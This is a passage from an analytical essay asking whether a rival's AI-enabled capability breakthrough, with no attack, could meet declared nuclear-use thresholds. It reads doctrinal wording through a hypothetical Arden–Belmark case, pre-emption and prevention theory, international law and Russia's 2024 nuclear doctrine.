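# Whether a rival's capability breakthrough, without any attack, can meet declared nuclear thresholds

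## Declared nuclear thresholds and the four kinds of condition they state

Most states with nuclear weapons publish statements about when they might use them, in white papers, presidential speeches, laws and periodic defence reviews. These statements differ widely in detail. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, while North Korean law lists five cases for use. France deliberately keeps its thresholds vague, and Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal, publishes none. Most of the published wording concerns familiar dangers such as missiles in flight, an invading army, or an attack with chemical or biological weapons.

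Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises a less familiar case. Suppose a state's intelligence service reports that, within a year or two, AI will enable a rival to find and destroy all of the state's nuclear weapons. The rival has not fired anything, crossed a border or issued an ultimatum, and it may describe the work as civilian research. The state may lose the means to refuse any later demand if it waits, but a nuclear strike would start a nuclear war against a country that has not attacked it. Does the state's published policy provide for nuclear use at that point?

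Forecasts differ on what a government would do if a rival made a capability breakthrough. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they also think that either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a leading AI power could reassure other states, similarly warns that adversaries could accept the danger of nuclear escalation to keep their sovereignty. What states have declared is a separate question from how they would behave, and a close reading of the declarations can answer much of it.

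### What the rival would be able to do

Nuclear deterrence rests on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. As long as enough of its force would survive to do unacceptable damage, attacking it is suicidal. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the usual ways to make a force survivable in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The United States spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. Whether weapons survive matters more than how many a state has, because one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and an attacker that misses a single submarine has probably gained nothing.

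A *disarming option* is a rival's ability to destroy or neutralise nearly all of a state's nuclear force before the state can use it. Strategists sometimes call such an attack a "splendid first strike". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, writes that the attacker must simultaneously prevent a launch on warning, find and sink the submarines, find and hit the mobile launchers, destroy the silos and intercept whatever gets through. It also needs leaders willing to break the taboo on nuclear use. Pimpale argues that expense, not physics, has kept this out of reach. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side building missiles always wins a spending contest. If AI took over most of the design and engineering work and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the side building interceptors would win.

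A *decapitation option* is a rival's ability to kill the leadership or cut the command links needed to order retaliation, without destroying the weapons themselves. The target is *nuclear command and control*, meaning the people, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and transmits the order. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the United States' nuclear command and control. Fear of decapitation already shapes at least one state's legislation. North Korea's 2022 law calls for "automatic" nuclear launches if an enemy threatens the leadership or the command system (Smith, *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, Reuters, 2022).

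Either option would count as a *capability breakthrough*, meaning a rival's gain of a new power to harm or coerce, before the rival uses it. Writers on AI and strategy focus most on a *decisive AI advantage*, a lead in AI large enough to let its holder override rivals' defences, including nuclear deterrence. The literature usually calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", and definitions vary in breadth. *Demonstrating Restraint* defines it very broadly as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, also treats permanence as central, with the leader able to hold or widen its lead for good past a certain point. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* uses a narrower, nuclear test, under which a state has the advantage once it can incapacitate all other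 arsenals simultaneously without suffering unacceptable damage in return. The narrow definition is more useful for comparison with nuclear doctrine because it specifies an effect on arsenals.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest fairly concrete routes to such an advantage. They expect AI-based intelligence work to make warheads, long-range missiles and submarines easier to locate, and autonomous weapons to strike command systems very fast. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* more speculatively raises the possibility of a "wonder weapon" based on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command and control.

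Many informed people doubt that a state will soon be able to disarm a nuclear rival in a first strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that warheads and missiles can run on 1950s technology, that nobody can hack directly into a weapon with no network connection, and that seawater blocks most of the signals that would reveal a submarine. The political scientist James Fearon argues, in an essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence. Winter-Levy adds that no state can rehearse a disarming strike against the real targets, so the attacker would have to trust a system it had never tried. These are strong reasons for doubt, but the question of thresholds still matters because a government acts on what it believes about its rival. Rendall and colleagues expect that even an unfounded fear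 of a first strike could make states quick to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

*First use* means using nuclear weapons before an adversary has used them. A state can do this without starting the war, for example by answering a conventional invasion with a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*, a country-by-country survey of declared policies, lists only China and India as having renounced first use. The other states that have declared a policy keep the option in some form. But a policy that allows first use may still require a non-nuclear attack, so knowing that a state allows it does little to show whether a breakthrough without an attack could meet the state's threshold. First use when no attack has occurred is pre-emptive if leaders believe an attack is imminent, and preventive if they expect the military balance to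 worsen.

### Published policy, secret guidance and the leader's decision

*Declaratory policy* is what a state says publicly about when it might use nuclear weapons. Political leaders also give military planners classified instructions, called *employment guidance*, on which targets and options to prepare. Outsiders seldom see this guidance and cannot assume that it matches the public policy, though it sometimes does. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States issued a classified presidential directive in 1997 that reaffirmed its public pledges not to use nuclear weapons against most states that lack them. The association adds that these pledges are non-binding.

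The decision to fire is a third matter, and very few people can make it. Official texts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a compilation for diplomats, assign it to the president in Russia and France and to the prime minister in Britain. As far as Goldstein and Salib can tell from public sources, the president alone can order a launch in the United States. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that each of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The prime minister may or may not have instructed him to retaliate, and British declaratory policy does not reveal which.

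A *declared threshold* is a condition, stated in declaratory policy, under which nuclear use becomes possible. Meeting the condition does not commit a state to nuclear use. Russia "reserves the right to employ nuclear weapons" in certain cases but does not promise to use them, and the same document then lists conditions that "enable the possibility" of use. American and British wording is weaker still, since both governments say only that they would *consider* nuclear use, and only in extreme circumstances.

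China's undertaking not to be the first to use nuclear weapons is a prohibition it has placed on itself. India's draft doctrine of 1999 contains something close to a promise, that India "will respond with punitive retaliation should deterrence fail". A state can also reserve a right to do something other than use nuclear weapons. Britain pledges not to use them against non-nuclear states that keep their treaty obligations, but reserves the right to review that pledge if new technologies with effects comparable to weapons of mass destruction make that necessary. A British government could invoke this right to withdraw the pledge, but not to justify a nuclear strike.

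The vagueness of these thresholds is mostly deliberate. France states openly that deterrence should "sow doubt in the mind of the adversary". According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistani officials have argued that a clear red line would let India's army know exactly how far it could safely go. A reader who finds a clause ambiguous may therefore be reading it correctly, and the ambiguity is poor evidence that the drafters had any particular scenario in mind, including one involving AI.

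### Four kinds of language

An *attack condition* is a threshold that an adversary meets only by using force or taking some other specified hostile action. One of Russia's conditions, for instance, is the "employment of nuclear or other types of weapons of mass destruction by an adversary". Such a condition is met only after something has happened to the state, its allies or its forces.

A *warning condition* depends on evidence that an attack has begun or is about to begin. One of Russia's declared conditions, for example, is the "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles". This condition can be met before any warhead lands, but the data must be reliable.

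With a *threat condition*, the drafters state the threshold as danger to survival, sovereignty or vital interests, and the words do not require any attack. North Korea's law, as APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* quotes it, covers the case in which a "catastrophic crisis threatens the existence of the state". (APLN is the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a body that works on nuclear risk in the region.)

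A *balance-of-power statement* names a rival's capabilities as dangers without making them grounds for nuclear use. Russia, in a list of military risks that it keeps apart from its conditions for use, includes "possession and deployment by a potential adversary of missile defence systems". Such statements often appear within a page of the actual thresholds and use some of the same words. For example, Russia's list of risks includes an adversary's possession and deployment of hypersonic weapons, while its conditions for nuclear use include an adversary launching them en masse and the weapons crossing the border.

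The distinction between having a weapon and launching it matters here because a rival that makes an AI breakthrough has a new capability but has not yet used it. Balance-of-power statements will therefore usually describe the breakthrough best, but they are the only kind of language discussed here that provides no basis for nuclear use. Quoting one as a threshold is a mistake, however well it describes the breakthrough.

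### Five questions for reading a clause

Even when two clauses fall under the same one of the four kinds, a situation can meet one and not the other. Five questions reveal most of these differences.

A clause may name an event, such as a launch or an invasion, or a condition, such as a "crisis" or a "threat", that may build for years. An event happens at a particular time, and people can usually agree afterwards that it happened. AI breakthroughs tend to be more like conditions. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and they expect governments to disagree about how far it has shifted the balance of power. A gradual gain in a rival's ability to track submarines may never meet a clause that requires an event with a date.

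Declared thresholds differ on who must cause the triggering event. France refers to "state-origin aggression", which excludes terrorists and, on its face, private firms. Russia's conditions mostly require an act by an adversary or an aggressor. North Korea's "catastrophic crisis" doesn't specify a cause, so as worded, a famine or a coup could meet it as easily as an act by a foreign enemy. This matters for AI because companies build most of the leading systems. Where a threshold requires an act by a state, somebody would have to show that the rival government, and not merely a laboratory on its territory, was responsible for the breakthrough.

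The clauses differ in how certain the evidence must be. Requiring "reliable data" sets a fairly demanding standard. North Korea's law sets a much lower one, covering a fatal attack on important strategic objects that is "judged to be on the horizon", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Radars and infrared satellites are built to provide reliable data on a missile launch, but nothing comparable exists for a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong, and if the attacker cannot test a disarming strike in advance, the intended victim is hardly better placed to know that it would work. A strict standard of evidence can therefore exclude a breakthrough that would otherwise meet the threshold.

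In practice, the leader who decides whether to use nuclear weapons also decides whether the declared condition has been met. France states explicitly that only its president may assess what the country's vital interests are. No court or ally reviews the finding before the order goes out. This weakens every other safeguard in the wording to some degree, since "reliable" means reliable in the opinion of one person and a few advisers. The safeguards still have some force, because a president's own officers can check their screens if he claims that missiles are in the air, though they can only agree or disagree if he claims that vital interests are in danger.

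Declared thresholds differ in whether they list every condition or only give examples. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, a formal statement of nuclear policy, leaves its list open in two places. It says that extreme circumstances "could include" significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, and it introduces its examples of such attacks with "include, but are not limited to", in the passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* quotes. Russia introduces its conditions with "as follows", which reads like a closed list, although Russia also allows itself to adjust the whole document as circumstances change. Even an open list has limits, because lawyers commonly read an unlisted item in the light of the listed ones. If every example is an attack, a reader who wants to add something that is not an attack needs to justify it.

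### Threat words that qualify and threat words that stand alone

The most common misreading of nuclear doctrine comes from words like "threat", "survival" and "vital interests", whose effect depends on whether they describe an attack. The phrase "an attack that threatens the survival of the state" requires an attack, and the attack must be grave enough to put survival in doubt. The threat words narrow this threshold by excluding border clashes and other attacks that the state could live through. The phrase "a threat to the survival of the state" does not require an attack, so the same words widen the threshold to cover anything that might bring the state down.

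A condition requires an attack if it still describes one without its threat words. One of Russia's conditions is aggression with conventional weapons "which creates a critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Without the threat words, it still describes aggression with conventional weapons, so it is an attack condition, and the threat words limit which attacks meet it. North Korea's phrase without its threat words is only a "catastrophic crisis", which doesn't mention an attack.

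Summaries easily lose the distinction between a condition that requires an attack and one that requires only a threat. The Arms Control Association paraphrased Russia's policy before its 2024 rewrite as nuclear retaliation when the "very existence of the state is in jeopardy". On its own, the quoted phrase seems to require only a threat. Only "retaliation", which is the association's own word, shows that an attack must come first, so quoting the phrase without it misstates the policy.

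Officials also do this to their own texts. At a Pentagon briefing on the 2018 review, a speaker read out the exact formula, which says the United States would consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances "to defend the vital interests" of itself, its allies and partners. The Daily Signal's *Goal of Nuclear Posture Remains Deterrence, Pentagon Official Says* reports that David Trachtenberg, then a senior Pentagon policy official, instead spoke of extreme circumstances "that threaten our vital interests". "Defend" at least suggests that someone is doing something to defend against, whereas any sufficiently alarming situation can "threaten" those interests. Neither version contains the word "attack", which makes this formula harder to classify than Russia's or North Korea's.

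The opposite mistake is to read an attack into a clause that doesn't mention one. Most of the five cases in the North Korean law concern attacks, under way or expected, so one could argue that the "catastrophic crisis" must also be military, and the drafters may have meant that. The APLN comparison reads the five cases more broadly, as together covering almost every thinkable crisis, nuclear, non-nuclear or political. Although context can support a narrow reading of free-standing threat words, it cannot add a requirement that the drafters left out.

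### One breakthrough under four clauses

A hypothetical case shows how the four kinds of language differ. Arden has silos, mobile launchers and four missile submarines. Its rival, Belmark, is using AI to build a network of satellites and underwater drones. Arden's intelligence service is confident that in eighteen months the network will continuously track all of Arden's launchers and submarines. Belmark has fired nothing, has not entered Arden's territory or computer networks, and has made no demands. There is no sign that its leaders have decided to attack.

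Each clause receives one of three verdicts. It *fits* if its words, in their ordinary sense, cover the facts and permit nuclear use. It *fits only if stretched* if the reader has to go beyond the facts, for example by treating an ability as an intention. It *does not fit* if its words require something that has not happened or do not concern nuclear use.

| Kind of language | Invented clause | Verdict |
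|---|---|---|
| Attack condition | Arden may use nuclear weapons in response to an armed attack on its nuclear forces. | Does not fit |
| Warning condition | Arden may use nuclear weapons when its president judges that an attack on its nuclear forces is approaching. | Fits only if stretched |
| Threat condition | Arden may use nuclear weapons when the survival of the state is under threat. | Fits |
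| Balance-of-power statement | Arden regards a rival's means of tracking its submarines as a military danger. | Does not fit |

The balance-of-power statement describes Belmark's network almost perfectly, but the network does not meet a nuclear threshold under it, because the statement does not permit Arden to do anything. The attack condition is not met either, because on the facts given Belmark has built something but has not attacked. This would be less clear if Belmark's engineers had planted software in Arden's command network in preparation, since Arden could then argue that the intrusion amounted to an armed attack.

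Arden's threat condition is the one that a breakthrough can meet. The clause does not mention intention and leaves the assessment to Arden's president, which weakens the objection that an ability is not a threat until its owner means to use it. The objection is still sensible advice to the president, since Belmark may have no such plan. If the clause required the survival of the state to be under threat "from armed attack", Arden's case would be much weaker, because its president would have to point to an attack or at least the prospect of one.

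A verdict of "fits" means only that the clause's wording covers the case. The clause permits nuclear use but does not recommend it over other options. Pimpale lists the main alternatives for a state in Arden's position, which are to build more launchers and submarines, negotiate limits on satellites and interceptors, or target the rival's AI programme directly by disrupting its supply chain or sabotaging its training runs. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that the great powers deter one another by threatening such sabotage.

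The warning condition depends most on timing. So far, the evidence shows only that Belmark is gaining the ability to attack. To invoke the clause, Arden's president must assume that Belmark would not build such a network unless it meant to strike, and must also count eighteen months as near. These assumptions would not be enough if the clause required reliable data on a launch. If, eighteen months later, the network is running, the two countries are in a crisis over something else, and Belmark's missile crews are on full alert with Arden's submarines marked on their screens, the president could judge that an attack is approaching without stretching the clause's wording, even though Belmark has not fired.

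## Pre-emptive and preventive use

Arden's president could order a nuclear strike today, while Belmark's tracking network is still eighteen months from completion, or in the later crisis, when Belmark's missile crews are on full alert. Firing today would be *preventive use*, striking because leaders expect the balance to worsen, though they do not believe an attack is imminent. Firing in the crisis would be *pre-emptive use*, striking first because leaders believe an enemy attack is imminent.

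"Pre-emptive" and "preventive" describe what the striker believes, so a president who fires on a false alarm has still acted pre-emptively. The terms also correspond roughly to the kinds of clause that states publish. A warning condition covers pre-emptive use, but only a threat condition is worded broadly enough to cover preventive use.

### Striking first and striking early

*Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and four colleagues, distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive attacks by motive. A pre-emptive attacker thinks a fight is about to start and would rather strike first than be struck first, while a preventive attacker thinks a fight will go better now than in a few years. The political scientist Jack Levy adds in *Preventive War* (2011) that pre-emptive attackers do not want a war but feel they have no choice, while preventive attackers want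 one now to avoid the risk of a worse one later.

Levy defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. He writes that a declining state fears losing bargaining leverage, facing growing demands from its rival, and fighting a war on worse terms. Because only the last of these involves fighting, a government can have a preventive motive without expecting its rival ever to attack. The concept therefore suits a decisive AI advantage, whose holder might get what it wants through demands alone.

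The two motives also call for different evidence. According to RAND, leaders who fear an immediate attack face weapons that already exist, and their main difficulty is telling whether the enemy means to use them. Leaders considering prevention have to forecast weapons that do not exist yet. They tend to infer the rival's hostility from a general theory about its regime or about rising powers, because there is no attack order to intercept. In his essay *Striking First* (2003), which shares RAND's title, Richard Betts considers pre-emption morally more legitimate than prevention because an army massing for attack is better evidence of a coming war than any prediction about the distant future. He warns that even this evidence is imperfect, because frightened states also mobilise to protect themselves.

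Some specialists doubt that the line between pre-emption and prevention is so clear. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argues that academics themselves have trouble drawing it and that much of the distinction expresses a moral preference. The foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray argues instead that officials have confused pre-emption, which is uncontroversial, with prevention, which is not. The same confusion appears in the debate on AI. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, warns of "pre-emptive war" before one side gains the advantage, but the cause it stresses is fear of future weakness, which would make the war preventive. Calling a strike "pre-emptive" matters because it makes the strike sound like self-defence.

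Pre-emptive wars are rare. Betts reports that a 1995 article by Dan Reiter found only three in a century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. RAND regards only the last as unambiguous. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts both kinds together and estimates that they make up between 19 and 33 percent of the seventy-nine major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars. Its best estimate is 29 percent, or about twenty-three wars. If Reiter is even roughly right, most of those were preventive. But no state has yet used a nuclear weapon for either reason, so the record shows that the preventive motive is common, not that it would lead a government to use nuclear weapons.

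Levy expects the preventive motive to be strongest when the coming shift in power is large, fast and permanent. He notes that a technological breakthrough can raise a state's strength in a single step, and that statistics on armies, economies and populations do not capture this jump. Writers who fear a decisive AI advantage describe a shift with all three features. The motive weakens if the declining state can protect itself in other ways, such as by finding allies or building more weapons. It also weakens if the rival could soon rebuild what a strike destroyed, or could hit back hard.

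These last considerations weigh heavily against a preventive nuclear strike on an AI programme. Rendall and colleagues doubt that an attacker could reliably eliminate such a programme. RAND adds that, except in the most desperate circumstances, a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state probably requires the ability to destroy every one of its weapons. A state that fears being disarmed can seldom disarm its rival, so striking first would invite retaliation. Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is like suicide for fear of death, and a nuclear power that attacked another could indeed be destroyed in return.

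### The commitment problem

Belmark could promise never to use the network against Arden. Arden would like to believe this, and Belmark may mean it, but the promise would provide little reassurance. This is a commitment problem, one of the main explanations for why wars happen.

War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should in principle leave both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, along with an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit to a settlement that both prefer, which political scientists call the *commitment problem*. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* applies this problem to a rising state. That state would gladly promise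 not to exploit its future strength, and its rival would gladly accept, but both know that nothing will enforce the promise once the rising state is stronger.

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that Arden and Belmark dispute a territory worth 100 a year to whoever holds it, and that only two years matter. Arden would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year but only 20 percent next year. The winner takes the territory for whatever time remains, and a war costs each side 20.

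- War this year is worth 120 to Arden (70 percent of 200, less 20) and 40 to Belmark (30 percent of 200, less 20).
- A peaceful division that gave Arden 130 and Belmark 70 would therefore suit both of them better than war.
- Belmark can hand over at most 100 in the first year, so it would have to pay the other 30 in the second.
- By then a war would be worth nothing to Arden (20 percent of 100, less 20), so Arden could not make Belmark pay.

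Arden therefore expects at most 100 from peace and 120 from war, so it attacks, even though both governments can describe a settlement that each would prefer to war.

This result depends heavily on how much each side loses by fighting. If each loses 50, attacking this year is worth only 90 to Arden, and it does better to accept the territory for one year and live with its decline. The threat of nuclear retaliation has the same effect on a much larger scale, which helps explain why nuclear powers have tolerated big changes in one another's strength. A disarming option would remove this restraint only for Belmark, which could attack without expecting retaliation. Arden would still face Belmark's full arsenal if it struck before the network was ready.

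Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind pre-emptive attack as behind preventive war. When striking first brings a great advantage, neither side can credibly promise to hold back, even if both want peace. In both kinds of war, the danger comes from a large and rapid shift in power, which a state fears will result from the rival's growth in the preventive case and from losses in the rival's first strike in the pre-emptive case.

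Governments can sometimes overcome the problem. Belmark could admit inspectors, or give up part of the network that would take years to replace, so that Arden had more than a promise to rely on. Rendall and colleagues mention that very advanced AI might itself help states make binding commitments. That would reassure Arden only if it could trust the AI, which is doubtful if Belmark built it.

### What striking and waiting might cost

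RAND reduces the decision to strike first to two variables: how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack, and how much better off the state would be by striking first. A capability breakthrough adds the possibility that the rival never attacks but uses its new power to dictate terms. The following example includes this possibility and uses hypothetical figures.

Suppose that a nuclear strike now would cost Arden 80, including the retaliation it must expect, and that being struck later would cost it 100. Subordination without war, in which Arden survives but has to do as Belmark demands, would cost 30. Let *q* be the chance that Belmark attacks if Arden waits. The expected cost of waiting is then

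100*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 70*q*.

Striking has the lower expected loss only if this exceeds 80, which requires *q* to be greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. Arden's president would have to think an attack more than twice as likely as not. Even then the strike would not necessarily be pre-emptive, because *q* does not include when the attack would come. A president who struck today, sure of an attack in ten years, would be acting preventively.

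The result changes if the president dreads subordination more. If subordination is rated at 60, the required chance of attack falls to 0.5, and at 75 it falls to 0.2. At 85, the expected loss from waiting is 85 + 15*q*, which exceeds 80 even when *q* is zero. Arden would then use nuclear weapons even if it were certain that Belmark would never attack. Such use would be purely preventive, and the case for it depends entirely on the judgement that losing independence is worse than fighting a nuclear war. Better intelligence about Belmark's intentions could not change that judgement.

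The example so far assumes that the breakthrough will work. Suppose instead that there is a 40 percent chance that it fails or that Arden finds a countermeasure, and that Arden then loses nothing by waiting. The expected loss from waiting falls to 60 percent of its earlier value. Since the worst outcome is a loss of 100, the expected loss from waiting is now at most 60, and striking is never better, whatever the chance of attack and whichever value the president puts on subordination. A much smaller chance of failure is often enough to favor waiting. If subordination is a loss of 85 and Belmark will certainly not attack, a 6 percent chance of failure makes the expected loss slightly smaller from waiting than from striking. Goldstein and Salib's reasons for doubting that AI could find every submarine are therefore highly relevant to the decision as well as to the technical forecast.

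Betts makes the same point without numbers. He argues that starting a war does certain harm, while the enemy may never attack, so those who want to strike bear the burden of proof. But leaders may not compare averages. Levy cites psychological research which finds that people accept bigger risks when they face losses. The figure of 80 might be an average of a small chance of escaping almost unharmed and a large chance of ruin. A president who thought subordination was certain might gamble on the small chance, even if waiting had the better average outcome.

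### The law of anticipatory self-defence

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state must wait until the attack has begun. Belmark has attacked nobody, so on this reading Article 51 would not permit Arden to use any force against the network, let alone nuclear weapons.

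Many lawyers read the word "inherent" as preserving an older right to act just before an attack. Their usual test comes from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Arden cannot meet this test eighteen months ahead, because it has plenty of time to deliberate and other means, such as building more launchers or negotiating. In the later crisis, with Belmark's forces on full alert, it would have a much better argument.

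RAND describes the traditional standard in similar terms, as requiring certain or nearly certain knowledge that an attack is imminent. It also records proposals to loosen that standard. One would let a state act when it is about to lose its last chance to forestall a threat, even if the attack itself is not near. RAND's example is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. This proposal suits Arden's case better than any other legal argument, because Arden would lose its chance to act once the network was complete. No such proposal had gained wide acceptance when RAND wrote. Arden would also gain little by stressing how terrible a disarming strike would be, because RAND found that most legal scholars do not think the scale of a threatened harm affects the legality of striking first.

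The US National Security Strategy of 2002 was the most prominent attempt to widen the idea of imminence. It argued that governments should adapt the concept to the capabilities and objectives of modern adversaries, and it contemplated action against threats "before they are fully formed". The document called this pre-emption, though by the usual definitions much of it was prevention. If other states adopted the same reasoning, they could treat an unused capability as an imminent threat, provided its owner also had hostile aims. However, the strategy applied the idea only to terrorists and to "rogue states" seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. RAND points out that the strategy also discussed dissuading potential rivals from trying to match American power, but did not suggest attacking them to prevent this. It therefore offers little support for striking a great power over an AI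 programme. It also concerned military force in general and set no threshold for nuclear use.

The UN replied in 2004 through the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed. The panel accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack if nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. It rejected a unilateral right to act against more distant threats, reasoning that allowing one state to do so would mean allowing all of them. It said a government with good evidence of such a threat should take it to the Security Council. Arden could follow this advice if Belmark were a minor power. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are permanent members of the council and could veto any resolution against themselves.

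In a non-binding advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice found in 1996 that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. By its president's casting vote after a seven-to-seven tie, the court added that it could not reach a definite conclusion about an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's "very survival" was at stake.

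These words do not give permission to a government that, like Arden's, believes its survival is at stake, because the judges left the question open. The reference to survival limits a case of self-defence and does not replace it, so Article 51 and the requirements of necessity and proportionality still apply. A state would first have to show that the law of self-defence applied to a capability its rival had not used, and the court's words on survival do not help it do that.

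The court also considered whether merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat of force. It said that this depends on the use of force the possessor has in mind. Ten years earlier, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, it had held that international law sets no limits on a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Both findings make it hard to treat a rival's new AI capability as a legal wrong in itself.

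Betts doubts that international law would stop a government that felt it had to act. He knows of no case in which leaders judged a war strategically necessary and then gave it up because international law forbade it. In his account, they decide first and look for a legal justification afterwards. According to RAND, the law matters more indirectly, because an attack that looks illegal loses more support abroad and might expose officials to prosecution. The law can also affect what governments publish. A government that wants its nuclear policy to look lawful has good reason to mention attack or self-defence in its thresholds. This would tend to keep preventive use out of the text, whatever leaders might do in an emergency.

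### A disarming option with no sign of intent

The hardest case to classify falls between Arden's two moments. Suppose Belmark has finished its network, it works, and Belmark could now destroy all of Arden's nuclear forces. But Belmark's missile crews are on ordinary duty, its diplomats are cordial, and Arden's spies have found no plan to attack. Arden's president decides to fire before Belmark can.

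This would probably feel like pre-emption to Arden's president and advisers. An attack could come at any minute and might give no warning, so the president faces the time pressure that usually goes with an imminent attack. The case also combines the commitment problems behind preventive war and pre-emptive attack, because Belmark cannot credibly promise to forgo its advantage in future bargaining or to refrain from striking today. Arden's military advisers may add the "use it or lose it" argument that a state should fire weapons it expects to lose.

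The strike would nevertheless be preventive, because the president has no reason to believe that an attack is coming. Only Belmark's *ability* to attack, or Arden's loss of its own ability to respond, has become imminent. RAND would count a strike as pre-emptive if leaders believed that the enemy was irrevocably committed to attacking, even if the date was not close. It also accepts that a pre-emptor may sometimes have to move before the enemy disperses its forces or receives new weapons, because pre-emption would be impossible afterwards. Both allowances assume an enemy that is expected to attack, and Arden has no evidence that Belmark will attack.

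RAND concedes that a closing window of opportunity can produce cases that are hard to label as pre-emptive or preventive, and it thinks the label may then matter little. That may be true for a strategist weighing the consequences of a strike, but the distinction matters a good deal in reading nuclear doctrine, because a clause that requires evidence of an approaching attack covers pre-emption and excludes prevention. If a closing window were enough to meet such a clause, the clause would in effect require only a threat, rather than warning of an attack, even though its wording had not changed.

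One serious objection is that intentions can change overnight, while capabilities take years to build. A prudent government should plan for what its rival can do, because it may be too late to react once the rival's intentions become visible. This is a good reason to disperse submarines and build more launchers, but it would make the definition of imminence too broad. Nuclear powers have been able to inflict enormous destruction on one another at short notice for decades, so if ability alone made an attack imminent, each would have been entitled to strike first throughout that time. The objector can answer that fear of retaliation restrained them, and that a disarming option removes this fear. That is correct and should raise the president's estimate of *q*, but it doesn't show that Belmark has decided to attack or is about to.

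The usual definition of prevention does not fit this case perfectly either. States act preventively because they expect the balance to worsen, but here it has already worsened. Arden fears how Belmark will use its position, first through demands and perhaps later through war. Levy lists both as consequences of decline, so the motive is still preventive, although the best time to act on it has passed. Before the network was finished, Arden could have hoped to strike while its submarines were hidden. Now Belmark may see the preparations and destroy the force before it fires.

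Arden could also provoke the imminent attack that it lacks evidence for. If it puts its forces on alert out of fear, Belmark may conclude that a strike is coming and prepare to fire first. Cold War strategists called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and Betts lists it among the reasons they worried so much about mistaken pre-emption. Once Belmark's crews began preparing to launch, Arden's president could truthfully report signs of an approaching attack. A strike at that point would be pre-emptive, and it could meet a warning condition that the breakthrough alone had not met.

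## Russia's list of military risks and its conditions for nuclear use

Russia lists the rival capabilities it fears and its conditions for nuclear use in the same short document, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Vladimir Putin approved the current version by Executive Order 991 on 19 November 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry published it in English. Paragraph 15 lists ten "main military risks", and paragraphs 18 and 19 state when Russia may use nuclear weapons. An AI breakthrough would resemble several of the risks, so whether it could meet Russia's declared threshold depends largely on whether a risk can become a condition for use.

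### The two lists

The risks include a potential adversary's missile defences, hypersonic weapons, unmanned combat vehicles and directed-energy weapons, as well as its "development and deployment" of anti-satellite weapons and of strike systems in space. Russia does not mention AI, but a rival that used AI to make interceptors cheap, as in Pimpale's example, would add to a danger already on the list. Sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers are harder to match to an item, because none of the ten concerns surveillance. Several items are about geography and politics, such as large exercises near Russia's borders. The Polish Institute of International Affairs notes in *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024) that such a list is unusual among nuclear states, and sees the latest additions as an attempt to discourage NATO from strengthening its defences.

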